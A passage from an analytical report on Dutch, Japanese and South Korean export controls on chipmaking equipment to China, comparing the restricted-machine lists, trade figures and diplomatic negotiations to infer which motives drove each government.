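Seoul's policy does not seem to have depended mainly on the president's attitude to Washington. If it had, Yoon would probably have restricted more than his successor, Lee Jae Myung, who took office in June 2025 promising pragmatic diplomacy. Yoon angered Beijing by criticizing attempts to change Taiwan's status by force, and at the Camp David summit in August 2023 he agreed with the American and Japanese leaders to cooperate more closely on export controls. His government then widened the Foreign Trade Act and proposed the 21 new items, but did not copy the Dutch or Japanese equipment lists.

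South Korea's response to the American rule of December 2024, which extended to Korean-made machines, was also cautious. Within days the trade ministry met equipment makers, who wanted it to take a more active role in protecting them from the effects of American policy. They also hoped for larger tax credits and quick passage of a bill to support the chip industry, according to Asia Economy's *'US Export Control Emergency' Semiconductor Equipment Industry, "Government Please Take Active Role"*.

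In August 2025 Lee said in Washington that South Korea could no longer rely on the United States for security while relying on China for its economy. He said it could not depart from basic American policy, but also had to manage relations with China because the two countries are close neighbours. Four days later, the US government announced the end of validated end-user status. The timing may have been a coincidence, but the decision gave Seoul little reason to think closer alignment would be rewarded.

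Lee's ministry has presented export controls largely as a service to industry. In April 2026 it held its first "trade-security dialogue" with companies in chips, AI and quantum technology, and promised to reflect their concerns in policy and international negotiations (ETNews, *美·中 반도체 수출통제…정부, 기업과 첫 무역안보 대화*). At an official ceremony in July, the ministry spoke of taking the lead in strengthening "industrial security" (Edaily, *무역안보의 날 기념식…산업부 "산업안보 주도적으로 강화"*).

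Yet Lee's ministry proposed the longer equipment list four days after that ceremony. The two governments differed more in how they spoke about China and Washington than in what they would restrict. Yoon held back despite his enthusiasm for the alliance, while Lee, who had a reputation for caution towards Washington, moved closer to the allied lists. That continuity suggests economic interests were the main constraint.

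### Slowing Chinese memory makers

South Korea has a commercial reason to support the controls. CXMT makes DRAM and YMTC makes NAND, so both Chinese firms compete directly with Samsung and SK Hynix. If they cannot buy advanced machines, they will find it harder to improve their chips or expand production. *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026) reports that analysts share this view and think further American restrictions could burden the Korean factories in China but help Korean companies keep their market position.

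Competition from Chinese memory chips is becoming more visible. In August 2026, *애플 몽니에도 끄떡없는 K반도체… 7월 수출 989억불 '훨훨'* by 안 discussed the possibility that Apple would use them, although South Korean chip exports had stayed above $40 billion for a second month. Controls might delay the loss of customers such as Apple.

No South Korean minister appears to have used this argument in public to justify equipment controls. Officials are paying attention to the competitors, though. In March 2025 the foreign ministry's economic-security centre published an analysis of China's memory industry and what it means for economic security (*경제안보 Review*, 2025). Kyunghee Kwon, a researcher at the state-funded Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade, came closer to the argument in comments reported in Asia Economy's *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers*.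 Kwon saw no damage to the Korean chip industry from American efforts to build supply chains without China, and thought South Korea should strengthen its position in them. But Kwon was not speaking for the government and did not mention CXMT or YMTC.

Seoul does apply the same reasoning to exports of know-how. According to an industry report cited by CSIS, it has repeatedly used its industrial-technology protection law to stop transfers to China that would harm Korean competitiveness, even when they had no direct link to weapons. Prosecutors have also charged former Samsung employees with leaking DRAM technology to CXMT. Protecting trade secrets is easier to justify to Beijing than keeping some Chinese factories from buying machines that other Chinese customers can buy.

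South Korea may also have had little to gain from arguing openly for the controls. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan supply most of the advanced machines, so their controls could slow CXMT and YMTC whether or not Seoul joined. Korean chipmakers would then get much of the benefit, and Seoul would avoid most of the blame.

### AI in the South Korean texts

South Korea's export rules mention AI more directly than the Dutch ones. The strategic-items list has an entry for chips used in AI. Before the proposed change, the entry covered only chips with both high computing performance and fast connections to other chips. According to BKL, the new version would drop the connection requirement and cover any chip above the performance threshold.

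In that entry, "AI" describes the product that needs a permit. The ministry gave coordination with other countries as its reason for the change, and international peace and national security as its reasons for the 21 items. Neither explanation presents advanced AI as a danger in itself or mentions AGI.

The foreign ministry's centre came closer to discussing an AI race in February 2026, in an article whose title referred to a new phase of AI competition originating in the United States (*경제안보 Review*, 2026). The article covered how Washington combined export controls and tariffs, including its decision to allow H200 sales to China. The wording presents the race as an American policy that South Korea must respond to.

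South Korea also has a supplier's interest in the AGI race. Its chip exports in August 2026 were 209% higher than a year earlier, a rise that 안 attributes to the AI boom. Officials could privately worry about AGI and still want to sell memory to the companies trying to build it, but nobody in Seoul appears to have publicly cited an AGI race as a reason to restrict chipmaking machines.

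## What was restricted and what was still sold

The Dutch and Japanese governments restricted machines for making the newest chips and left most machines for older chips alone. South Korea has started to copy part of their lists of restricted machines. Since most weapons use older chips, the lists look more like an effort to keep China behind in advanced chips than an effort to keep chips out of weapons generally. But the lists also fit the narrower military argument that Dutch and Japanese ministers made, which was about advanced chips and advanced weapons. China bought more foreign machines in 2023 and 2024 than before the controls.

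### What each rationale predicts

A government worried about weapons in general would restrict machines for making older chips, or it would leave the machines unrestricted and block sales to military buyers. A government worried only about advanced weapons and the supercomputers used to design them would restrict machines for making advanced chips, but could still approve sales to factories it trusted.

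The technological-lead and AGI-race rationales would both justify restricting advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips that supply data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it busy. But they should lead governments to act with different urgency. A government that expected a decisive race would give little notice, refuse nearly every licence and stop the servicing of machines already in China, while one that only wanted to stay ahead could be more patient.

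Under the economic-security rationale, a government afraid of depending on Chinese chips would instead restrict machines for making older chips, because carmakers and other industries buy those chips in bulk. It would also guard its toolmakers' know-how against allies as well as rivals.

Several of these predictions overlap, so the list of restricted machines alone is not enough to establish why a country joined or resisted the controls. How officials treat buyers, servicing and timing is more informative.

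### The three lists

| | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in force | 1 September 2023; 7 September 2024; 1 April 2025 | 23 July 2023; 28 May 2025 | Four entries by mid-2026; expansion planned for 1 September 2026 |
| Machine types | Lithography, deposition, crystal growth, EUV pellicles; from 2025 also cleaning, inspection and measurement | Lithography, deposition, etching, cleaning, heat treatment, inspection; from 2025 also ion implantation and measurement | Planned additions: lithography, deposition, crystal growth, EUV pellicles |
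| Sample thresholds | Immersion machines that align layers to within 1.50 nm (2023) or 2.40 nm (2024) | Imprint lithography aligned to within 4.0 nm; inspection for defects of 21 nm or less (both 2025) | Deposition in gaps under 25 nm wide |
| Destinations | All outside the EU | All, with easier terms for 42 | No country named |
| Servicing | Licence for specially designed parts, and for software and know-how for using the machines | Licence for parts, accessories and operating software | No separate entry among the planned additions |
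| Licensing policy | Case by case | Case by case for China; bulk licences for partners | Permit; exporter must verify buyer and end user |

The Dutch and Japanese additions to export controls in 2025 share several exact figures, which the two governments probably did not choose independently. According to the Staatscourant and METI, both cover inspection machines that find defects of 21 nanometres or less, some measuring machines accurate to 0.5 nanometres, and devices that raise the output of an immersion machine by at least 1%.

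South Korea's planned entries even use the EU list's numbering. For example, the code 3B501.n.5 refers to the same type of deposition machine in BKL's summary of the Korean proposal and in the Staatscourant's conversion table for the EU list. This copying makes each list weaker evidence of its own government's priorities, because officials may have adopted an entry mainly to match their partners.

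CISTEC calculated that one of the 11 deposition entries in the draft Japan published in 2023 covered more than 95% of what the United States had listed in October 2022. The other ten covered machines that Washington had not listed. Japan therefore did more than copy the American list, although the United States could already block many of those sales by restricting what particular factories could buy.

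The planned Korean additions leave out etching, cleaning and inspection machines, as well as the photoresist strippers that PSK sells. The tighter controls have still affected companies. *Çip ihracatında izin krizi* (Oral, 2026) reported in mid-September that some South Korean permits for chip equipment were taking more than two months instead of a few days. Firms that redesigned products to avoid the restrictions were adding up to 20% to their costs. The delays could be due to tougher scrutiny of buyers or just to more applications.

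### Advanced processors and stacked memory

Five of Japan's 23 original entries concern EUV. They cover pellicles, machines for making pellicles, machines that apply and develop resist, and machines that coat or inspect EUV photomasks. Chinese factories could not buy EUV lithography machines anyway, so these entries did little to limit what those factories could make in 2023. The entries would matter if China built its own EUV machine and needed the related equipment. A government would want such entries if it were trying to preserve a long-term lead or were worried about Chinese weapons in the 2030s.

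The 2025 additions extended the controls to memory. Japan added machines for etching through-silicon vias, the vertical holes that carry wiring through a chip, which memory makers use to connect the stacked chips in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). METI's entry covers a machine if it can etch silicon faster than 7 micrometres a minute, keep the depth even to within 2% across the wafer, and make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. Japan also added design software for packages that combine several chips.

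Both countries also restricted machines that deposit insulating films inside holes at least about 50 times as deep as they are wide. DRAM makers need these films for the tiny capacitors that each store one bit.

These additions are close to what we would expect under the technological-lead rationale, but Japanese officials gave a military reason. *Japan plans to curb exports of chips and quantum-computing tech* (Negishi, 2025) reports that they wanted to prevent use in weapons, and that advanced chips could give precision-guided weapons more computing power.

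That example does not fit the chips Japan chose to control at the same time. The control starts at a "total processing performance" of 6,000, a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. A chip reaches that score with 375 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia's A100, a data-centre processor from 2020, falls short of it. Chips above the threshold use far too much electricity for most missiles, but an army could use them to design weapons or analyse intelligence, which would have been a better military argument for controlling them.

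Later METI slides show that Japan has judged these chips by processing performance alone since February 2026. South Korea proposed the same change in July 2026. The Japanese revision did not change any entries for chipmaking machines.

Japan's new list entries for rapid heat treatment and for one kind of ion implantation cover only machines for wafers at least 300 millimetres across. Factories make many older and specialized chips on smaller wafers, including chips for radios and power supplies. A government trying to keep ordinary chips out of weapons would have little reason to exclude machines for those wafers.

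Separately from its machine controls, Japan keeps a list of suspicious foreign organizations whose purchases of any dual-use item need official scrutiny. It added 42 entries in early 2025. Negishi reports that about 110 Chinese companies, research institutes and other bodies were then on the list. The list is better evidence of a military motive than the machine controls are, because it is based on who is buying and can cover equipment that is not advanced.

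The United States restricts nearly all American machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, whereas Japan restricts only the machines on its list. CISTEC told METI that a list was clearer and less burdensome for exporters. It also thought that Japan's list covered only certain chokepoints and left out many other machines usable in advanced production. A Japanese company could therefore sell an unlisted machine to a factory that an American competitor could not supply, unless Japanese officials intervened for another reason.

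This gap counts against the AGI-race rationale. An advanced factory needs hundreds of machines, and a government determined to stop AI chip production would consider the factory receiving a machine as well as the machine itself. The gap is easier to explain if Japan wanted to protect its companies' sales or believed that blocking a few essential steps was enough.

### Where the Dutch drew the line on immersion machines

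ASML's immersion DUV machines show how much can depend on a small technical choice. The Netherlands also changed its policy on these machines, so the rationales can be tested at two dates.

The first test in the regulation of June 2023, published in the Staatscourant, is the Wassenaar formula for the smallest feature a machine can print, with the same 45-nanometre threshold but a factor of 0.25 instead of 0.35. For an immersion machine with an aperture of 1.35, the sum is:

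0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 35.7 nanometres

Changing that one factor allowed the rule to cover immersion machines but not "dry" machines, which shine the same light through air. Dry machines cannot have an aperture above 1, so their result under the formula is never below 48.25 nanometres.

Dry lithography machines can print the layers of many older chips, including the types found in most weapons. Neither the 2023 rule nor its extensions restricted these machines, although a broad military rationale would have required it.

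The second test concerns overlay, which measures how accurately a machine places a new pattern on top of one it printed earlier. Overlay matters for every chip but is critical in multiple patterning, where a small error changes the width of the gaps between neighbouring lines. The 2023 rule covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. ASML identified these as its NXT:2000i and later models.

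The older NXT:1980i has a rated overlay of about 1.6 nanometres, a tenth of a nanometre above the Dutch threshold, so it remained free of Dutch controls. It could still help make advanced chips. TSMC used immersion machines of roughly that generation, without EUV, to make its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018.

The 2023 line makes most sense as a deliberately small step, which fits the Dutch minister's description of the controls as surgical. None of the broad rationales explains it well. A government seeking the largest possible lead, or one worried about a race to AGI, would have restricted the NXT:1980i too, since Chinese factories could use it for advanced chips.

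In October 2023 the United States claimed control over immersion machines that the Dutch had left out of their own controls. Its new rule covered machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres if they were going to advanced Chinese factories. ASML said the rule affected its NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In September 2024 the Dutch government added the same range to its own list, according to the Staatscourant. ASML then had to apply to The Hague for a licence to export those models, whatever the buyer planned to make.

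The official reason, that the machines are useful for making advanced military chips, had applied equally in 2023. SMIC's progress since then may have changed Dutch officials' minds, but the Dutch controls covered the same range of machines as the American ones, which suggests a second motive: to bring decisions about a Dutch company back to the Netherlands. That motive is closer to economic security than to concern about AI.

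The wider 2024 rule also covers many ordinary sales. Factories use the NXT:1980i to make 28-nanometre chips for cars and household goods. The rule works as a control on advanced chips if Dutch officials approve machines for those factories but refuse them to makers of AI chips. Refusing both would make it a broader attempt to limit Chinese industry. The government expected nine applications at first and five a year after that, but these figures do not show how many machines were involved or how officials decided.

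Japan may have controlled a wider range of immersion machines from the start. CISTEC asked METI in April 2023 to add an overlay limit, apparently because the draft had none. It argued that a future international agreement might need one. Nikon, Japan's only maker of immersion machines, sells far fewer than ASML, so Japan would have lost fewer sales from a broad control than the Netherlands would have.

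### Upgrades and repairs

In 2025 both governments restricted devices that make an immersion machine at least 1% faster. This may be the entry on either list that reveals the most about the reasons for the controls. A faster machine produces more wafers but does not print finer features. Speed therefore matters much more to a company trying to make AI processors by the hundred thousand than to a weapons programme that needs a few thousand special chips and can wait for a slow machine.

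The entry therefore suggests concern about the quantity of advanced chips, which the technological-lead and AGI-race rationales predict. This is not proof of either rationale, because an army that wants large AI systems or supercomputers also needs many chips. The idea may also have come from Washington, since the two governments evidently worked from shared wording.

Neither the Netherlands nor Japan has banned the servicing of machines that China already owns. The Dutch rules require licences for specially designed parts, and for software and know-how needed to use the listed machines. In EU export law, "use" includes maintenance and repair, so the Dutch government could interrupt much of ASML's servicing by refusing licences. METI's overview of Japan's 2023 rule lists software for using the machines and know-how for designing and making them, but not know-how for repairing them, although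 the underlying entry also covers parts and accessories.

Chinese factories make their advanced chips on machines they already have, and those machines need regular adjustment and new parts. A government that expected a decisive race would therefore have an obvious reason to block servicing. The proposed MATCH Act would bar ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). Case-by-case licences for this work suit a government that wants influence over Chinese factories without shutting them down.

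### Sales rose as the controls arrived

SEMI, the industry's trade association, put spending on chipmaking equipment in China at $28.3 billion in 2022, $36.6 billion in 2023 and $49.6 billion in 2024. These totals include machines from American and Chinese makers and purchases by foreign-owned factories. Chinese customs figures, which cover only imports, also show a rise in 2023, of 14% to almost $40 billion. In each of the three quarters to March 2024, at least half of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment went to China.

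China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 (about €2.9 billion) to 26% in 2023 and 36% in 2024 (about €10.2 billion). It was about a third in 2025, and the company expects around 20% for 2026. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to 44% in the following year, and it was still 44% in 2024. Negishi reports that Japanese toolmakers as a group had record sales in 2024, helped by Chinese demand.

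Some of China's buying in 2023 was stockpiling. Buyers had nearly six months' warning of the first Dutch rule, and after it took effect ASML could still use existing licences to ship most of the newly restricted models until the end of the year. China's share of the company's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. In December, Chinese imports of Dutch lithography machines reached about $1.1 billion, roughly eleven times as much as a year earlier.

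ASML gave another explanation, saying that most of its 2023 deliveries to China filled orders from 2022 or earlier, when it could not keep up with demand, and that customers elsewhere had postponed theirs. Both explanations can be right, because some Chinese factories probably placed those earlier orders in anticipation of restrictions. Much of the trade was also in machines that the Dutch rule did not cover. ASML expected the Dutch and American controls together to reduce its Chinese sales by only 10 to 15% in 2024.

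Later rules gave buyers different amounts of notice. The Dutch extension of September 2024 took effect the day after publication. The government said this would prevent serious disadvantages for the industry. Chinese buyers already knew that the United States had restricted the same machines, so the extension was not a complete surprise. The Dutch government gave companies about 11 weeks to prepare for the January 2025 extension. Japan released a draft of its 2025 additions in January and published the final version two months before it took effect.

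Such delays are some evidence that ministers did not fear an imminent military or AGI breakthrough. The evidence is limited because governments normally give exporters notice, and the Dutch explanation of the 2023 rule refers to a minimum period between publication and entry into force. But ministers could have asked for an exception if they thought the danger was urgent, so they were at least willing to let more machines leave for the sake of an orderly start.

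The fall in China's share of ASML's sales since 2024 needs similar care, because the share can nearly halve while the value of the machines China buys hardly changes. AI has increased demand for ASML's machines everywhere, and Quell reports that the company had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the whole year ran at that pace, a 20% share would be worth about €9.4 billion, slightly below the Chinese total for 2024.

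To isolate the effect of the controls, a researcher would have to compare sales of restricted and unrestricted machines before and after each rule took effect. For example, they could check whether sales of the NXT:2000i to China fell relative to sales of dry machines, and whether the same happened in other countries. This is difficult because customs codes put very different lithography machines in one category. Early buying also distorts the comparison, because it raises sales before a rule and lowers them afterwards. A simple before-and-after comparison for 2023 would suggest that the controls increased trade.

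Even a good estimate of that effect would reveal little about a government's motives, because different motives could produce the same exports. A government might allow sales of older machines because it saw no military risk, because it wanted the income, or because it thought China's own toolmakers would advance faster if China lost its Western suppliers. Import figures also count a machine for Samsung's factory in Xi'an as a sale to China, although a government worried about the Chinese army would view it very differently from a machine for the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

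Refused licence applications would be better evidence, but the Dutch government's monthly list of licences doesn't include them. If officials turned down a buyer with military links but approved a civilian factory making equally advanced chips, that would support the military rationale. If they refused both, that would support the technological-lead rationale.

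## How the agreements were negotiated

The allies may have adopted the controls because the United States pressed them to, whatever they believed about the Chinese army or AI. The negotiations are better evidence of their motives than their public statements, because a minister who gave in to pressure would give much the same reasons as one who agreed. The negotiations show how much the United States relied on persuasion, on rewards and on threats.

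Much of what outsiders know about the talks comes from unnamed officials, who may have wanted to claim credit or avoid blame. The fullest expert accounts are in *The Post-October 7 World*, a CSIS collection edited by Allen (2023), with chapters by Rem Korteweg on the Netherlands, Kazuto Suzuki on Japan and Wonho Yeon on South Korea. Suzuki also advises METI, so he is not a neutral observer of Japanese policy. All three wrote before the harder bargaining of 2024.

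### The EUV machine that never reached China

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, probably SMIC. American officials first looked for a legal way to block the sale, according to the Reuters investigation *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020). They could require an American licence if American parts made up more than 25% of the machine's value. The Commerce Department audited the machine and found that the share of American parts was too low.

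Washington therefore had to rely on diplomacy. Defense Department officials discussed the security risks with their Dutch counterparts several times. In June 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, officials gave him an intelligence report on what might follow if China got the technology.

The account of these private talks comes from unnamed sources, but a public Dutch database supports the dates. ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, and no new one appeared in the next eight weeks. Rutte received the intelligence report almost three weeks after the licence expired, so the report cannot have caused it to lapse. At most, it helped persuade the Dutch government not to issue another.

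In an internal strategy of October 2020, which Korteweg quotes, the Dutch defence ministry warned that exporting EUV machines to China would make it considerably more likely that a NATO country would one day face advanced Chinese-made weapons, especially if China sold the weapons to others. The ministry also mentioned economic dependence and the "emphatic appeal" from the United States, which it called the Netherlands' most important security partner.

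This is good evidence of conviction, because the ministry was writing for colleagues and made a specific military argument. But it was writing more than a year after the American campaign, and it listed the American request as one of its reasons.

### From the October 2022 rule to the January 2023 understanding

Immersion machines were much harder for the Dutch to give up. ASML sold €5.4 billion of DUV machines in 2020, and the advanced types accounted for almost €4 billion of that, according to Clingendael Spectator's *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy*. In March 2021, an American commission on AI had recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan deny export licences by default for these machines as well as for EUV. A senior Commerce official brought up new controls in The Hague in June 2022, but Washington had no agreement when it restricted its own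 companies that October.

The United States took a risk by imposing controls before its allies did. CSIS estimated that Dutch or Japanese help could have restarted China's chip industry within a year or two, and American toolmakers would then have lost their Chinese sales for almost no benefit. This gave the allies a strong bargaining position. Washington accepted the risk partly because Chinese factories were buying machines as fast as they could, and partly to show that it would not ask allies to accept losses it refused to accept itself.

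That second reason seems to have persuaded the Japanese. According to Suzuki, they had seen Trump's tariffs as the work of China hawks or an effort to protect American jobs. Biden's controls hurt American companies, which convinced the Japanese that Washington was serious about China's military build-up and American technological superiority.

The Dutch bargained more openly. In November 2022 Schreinemacher told the newspaper NRC that her country would "not copy the American measures one-to-one", as The Japan Times (2022) reported. Micky Adriaansens, the economics minister, wanted something substantial in return for new restrictions, according to CEPA's *Dutch Dilemma*. ASML's chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, complained that American firms had replaced his company's lost sales in China after 2019. He also doubted the security benefit because he thought China already had the chips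 it needed for military uses.

That month Alan Estevez, the Commerce official then in charge of export controls, travelled to the Netherlands with a White House colleague. On 12 December Bloomberg reported that the Dutch and Japanese had agreed in principle to adopt some of the American measures, according to Jeong's *US Semiconductor Regulations Challenged by China at WTO*. Eight days later, Dutch ministers told parliament that no change of policy was then at issue. Both accounts can be true only if the agreement in principle was very loose.

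Biden met Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, on 13 January 2023 and Rutte on 17 January. Jake Sullivan brought Dutch and Japanese officials together in Washington on 27 January. The Associated Press article *Biden’s huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch* (Durbin and Madhani, 2023) reported a deal, relying on one unnamed person. Rutte said only that his government communicated about the subject "in a very limited way" because it was so sensitive.

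No government published the terms. Sources told CSIS that the Dutch and Japanese had agreed to restrict advanced lithography machines and to prevent backfilling. CSIS inferred the rest from the American rules and Dutch law, concluding that the agreement probably covered immersion machines. But the Dutch regulation published in June left out the older immersion models. Either Washington had accepted less than CSIS thought, or the Dutch had interpreted the agreement narrowly.

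In October 2023 the United States claimed control over exports of those older models to advanced factories. The new rule applied to machines containing any American parts, which removed the obstacle that had stopped officials in 2018. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, citing Reuters, reported that Dutch MPs from several parties challenged the trade minister over the rule. This is the clearest case of compulsion in the first year, because Washington imposed restrictions that The Hague had declined to impose.

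Adriaansens had asked for something in return, but none of these accounts describes anything given in exchange. However, the United States did add SMEE, the Chinese lithography firm, to its Entity List in December 2022, and CSIS thought this probably helped win Dutch and Japanese support. The listing limited SMEE's access to foreign components, which made it less of a threat as a future competitor to ASML and Nikon.

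Japan settled the details with less public argument. Suzuki writes that the government talked to Washington for more than six months while working out with Japanese toolmakers which machines to list. Business groups did not object publicly, but he explains that companies in Japan usually resolve such matters privately with officials, so their silence does not show that they agreed.

### South Korea outside the room

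The United States did not include South Korea in these talks. Yeon complains that Seoul was one of the governments most affected but knew nothing of what the others were deciding, and writes that this "should never happen again".

Washington held separate talks with Seoul, mostly about Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China. American officials had meant to spare such factories from the harshest of the October 2022 rules, but the published text did not exempt them, industry sources told Reuters. Washington corrected this within days by granting the one-year exemptions. In February 2023 Estevez said the companies would probably face a cap on how advanced their production in China could become.

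According to Yeon, a cap on memory chips would be particularly damaging because older memory is hard to sell, while older processors still find buyers. He thought American pressure gave Seoul a reason to join allied chip forums, where it might persuade Washington to moderate its controls. A government could therefore join such a group mainly to restrain the country leading it, so membership alone would not prove that it shared that country's aims.

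### The threat of 2024

By 2024 Washington wanted the allies to go further. In April it was urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that Chinese customers already owned, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). American officials had also asked South Korea to restrict equipment for making advanced processors and memory, according to press reports that spring.

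In mid-July, news reports again citing unnamed sources said Washington had warned The Hague and Tokyo, much more bluntly, that it might apply the foreign direct product rule to ASML and Tokyo Electron if they kept giving China access to advanced technology. Two weeks later, Reuters' *US exempts allies from new China chip equipment export rule* (2024) reported that the planned rule would exempt Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

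The threat may have been a bluff, or the allies may have promised enough in private to avoid it. Their public concessions that autumn were small. In September the Dutch took over licensing of the older immersion machines that Washington already controlled. Techzine's *Dutch government 'harmonizes' ASML restrictions with US* described this as the same rules under a different regulator.

In a letter to Japan's ambassador that autumn, the House Select Committee on the CCP asked Japan for tighter controls and implied that they should extend to machines for much older chips, of roughly 50 to 180 nanometres. The Biden administration's own controls did not go that far. According to the news site Domino Theory, the administration wanted Japan to limit servicing and might also have wanted it to restrict photoresist, which Chinese factories buy mainly from Japanese firms.

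Domino Theory reports that a Japanese research institute found that Japan's own restrictions tended not to reduce its exports, while American restrictions applied through the foreign direct product rule did. This helps to explain why the United States kept pressing Japan, which already had controls, and why the threat to apply the rule was credible. A Japanese trade ministry official told Reuters of an "odd discomfort" with American methods and said there was no need to name the target country, but did not dispute that the machines should be controlled.

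These letters continued in April 2026, when the committee's chair urged the secretary of state to curb Dutch sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

### Who escaped the December 2024 rule

The rule of 2 December 2024 turned the threat into law but exempted the two countries that had been its main targets. To be exempt, a country had to have "equivalent" controls. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* quotes the definition, which requires the country to list the same item and apply the same licensing policy.

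Taken literally, this test was hard to meet. The United States presumes that it will deny licences for most sales of advanced machines to Chinese-owned factories, while the Netherlands and Japan say they decide case by case. Yet the United States put both on its list of 33 exempt countries. It may have accepted their controls as close enough, or known that they were refusing more licences than they admitted. Suzuki had expected Japan to refuse licences for China in practice, regardless of its formal rules.

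The list also includes allies that make no such equipment, whose exemption Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* calls more symbolic than substantive. For the advanced machines the rule covers, the exemption depends on where the exporter is:

| Shipment to China | American licence needed under the new rule? |
|---|---|
| ASML machine sent from the Netherlands | No |
| Tokyo Electron machine sent from Japan | No |
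| Dutch or Japanese company's machine sent from Malaysia or Singapore | Yes |
| South Korean machine sent from South Korea | Yes |

The treatment of factories abroad benefited the Dutch. Early in 2024 ASML had threatened to leave the Netherlands. CSIS points out that American controls would now apply to the company if it moved to a country such as Malaysia, so it had less reason to leave.

South Korea lost the exemption that Reuters had reported in July. American officials told CSIS that they wanted to give Seoul an incentive to join the arrangement with Japan and the Netherlands. CSIS saw a significant risk that South Korean suppliers would fill the gap left by the controls for some kinds of deposition machine. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said that week that she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea".

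If Seoul adopted equivalent controls, its toolmakers would deal with Korean officials instead of American ones. But Beijing could then blame Seoul for any sale they lost, which weakened Seoul's incentive to adopt the controls. CSIS thought South Korea might therefore prefer to remain subject to the American rule.

The same package restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) newer than a generation introduced in 2016. This mattered a great deal to South Korea because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's HBM, and Samsung was Huawei's main supplier. The United States did not legally need South Korea's consent, since both companies make their chips on American machines. This probably explains why American officials put less effort into persuading South Korea than the Netherlands and Japan.

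The allies seem to have won some concessions on the rule's contents. *U.S. tightens curbs on China's access to AI memory, chip tools* (Hawkins, 2024) reports that the rule stopped short of earlier proposals to sanction more of China's leading chip firms. The rule did not list CXMT, the Chinese DRAM maker, which was buying a great deal of foreign equipment. CSIS cites an unconfirmed trade-press report that the Japanese government had argued forcefully against listing it. If the report is true, Japan was protecting its toolmakers' sales to a company that might one day make memory for Chinese AI chips.

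In January 2025 the Netherlands and Japan both announced further controls, which have exact figures in common. They may have promised these controls in return for the exemption, but no such bargain has become public. The Dutch additions also meant that ASML would apply to The Hague rather than Washington for export licences, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*.

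### What China threatened and did

China responded to the first round of controls mainly by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in some specialized chips, fibre optics and infrared equipment. China produces nearly all the world's gallium and most of its germanium. In early July 2023, days after the Dutch published their regulation, Beijing announced that exporters would need licences for both metals from 1 August, and prices rose immediately.

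Beijing cited security for its licence requirement and named no target, much as the Dutch and Japanese had done. Suzuki thought the requirement was aimed at Japan, which Beijing saw as the weak link, because it came just after Japan tightened its own controls. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) treats it as retaliation for American chip controls. The timing fits either explanation, and a single requirement could put pressure on all three governments.

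Neither the Netherlands nor Japan withdrew its controls. Suzuki told Schneider in a spring 2024 interview (*Japan's Economic Security Renaissance*) that fear of retaliation was not a major factor in Japan, because China used economic coercion whether or not it was provoked. He cited 2010, when China stopped exporting rare earths to Japan after the Japanese coast guard arrested a Chinese fishing captain.

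Tokyo seems to have become more cautious later that year. Domino Theory cites a Bloomberg report that China had privately threatened "severe" economic retaliation if Japan restricted more equipment. Japan still added machines to its list in 2025, though the threat may have influenced the timing or the choice of items.

After the United States issued its December 2024 rule, China retaliated mainly against the United States. It banned exports of gallium and germanium to American buyers (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024) and opened a competition investigation into Nvidia. The allies avoided much of the retaliation because they had let the United States lead.

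### Conviction, reward and pressure

The Netherlands is the hardest of the three to classify. Korteweg doubts it would have adopted such extensive controls without the American campaign, and says Dutch business people widely believe American pressure was the main cause. Dutch policymakers said they would have reached the same conclusion given more time. Nobody can test that claim, but the defence ministry's 2020 strategy makes it plausible for EUV machines. It is less plausible for immersion machines because, according to Korteweg, officials considered them less sensitive at the time.

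In January 2025, Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, said that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard", but also that the Netherlands and the United States were "aligned" on China, according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). American pressure probably determined which machines the Dutch restricted and when, while their own worries about China made it easier for them to agree.

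The Dutch also had a security motive that had little to do with Chinese weapons. Korteweg notes that the Netherlands needs transatlantic unity because of the Russian threat to Europe. OSW's *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023) concluded that the Dutch government put its relations with Washington ahead of cooperation with China. A government can therefore have sound military reasons to restrict machines it does not consider very dangerous, because doing so helps it keep the ally that protects it.

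Japan acted more out of conviction. Suzuki told Schneider that American pressure was "a good excuse" for the government to accept the limits, because it made the loss of Chinese sales easier to explain to shareholders. This suggests that the government already wanted the limits, or at least did not much mind them. But Suzuki also wrote in 2023 that Japan, as an ally, had "no choice but to support" American policy towards China. The second remark is more telling, because he has reason to present METI's decisions favourably.

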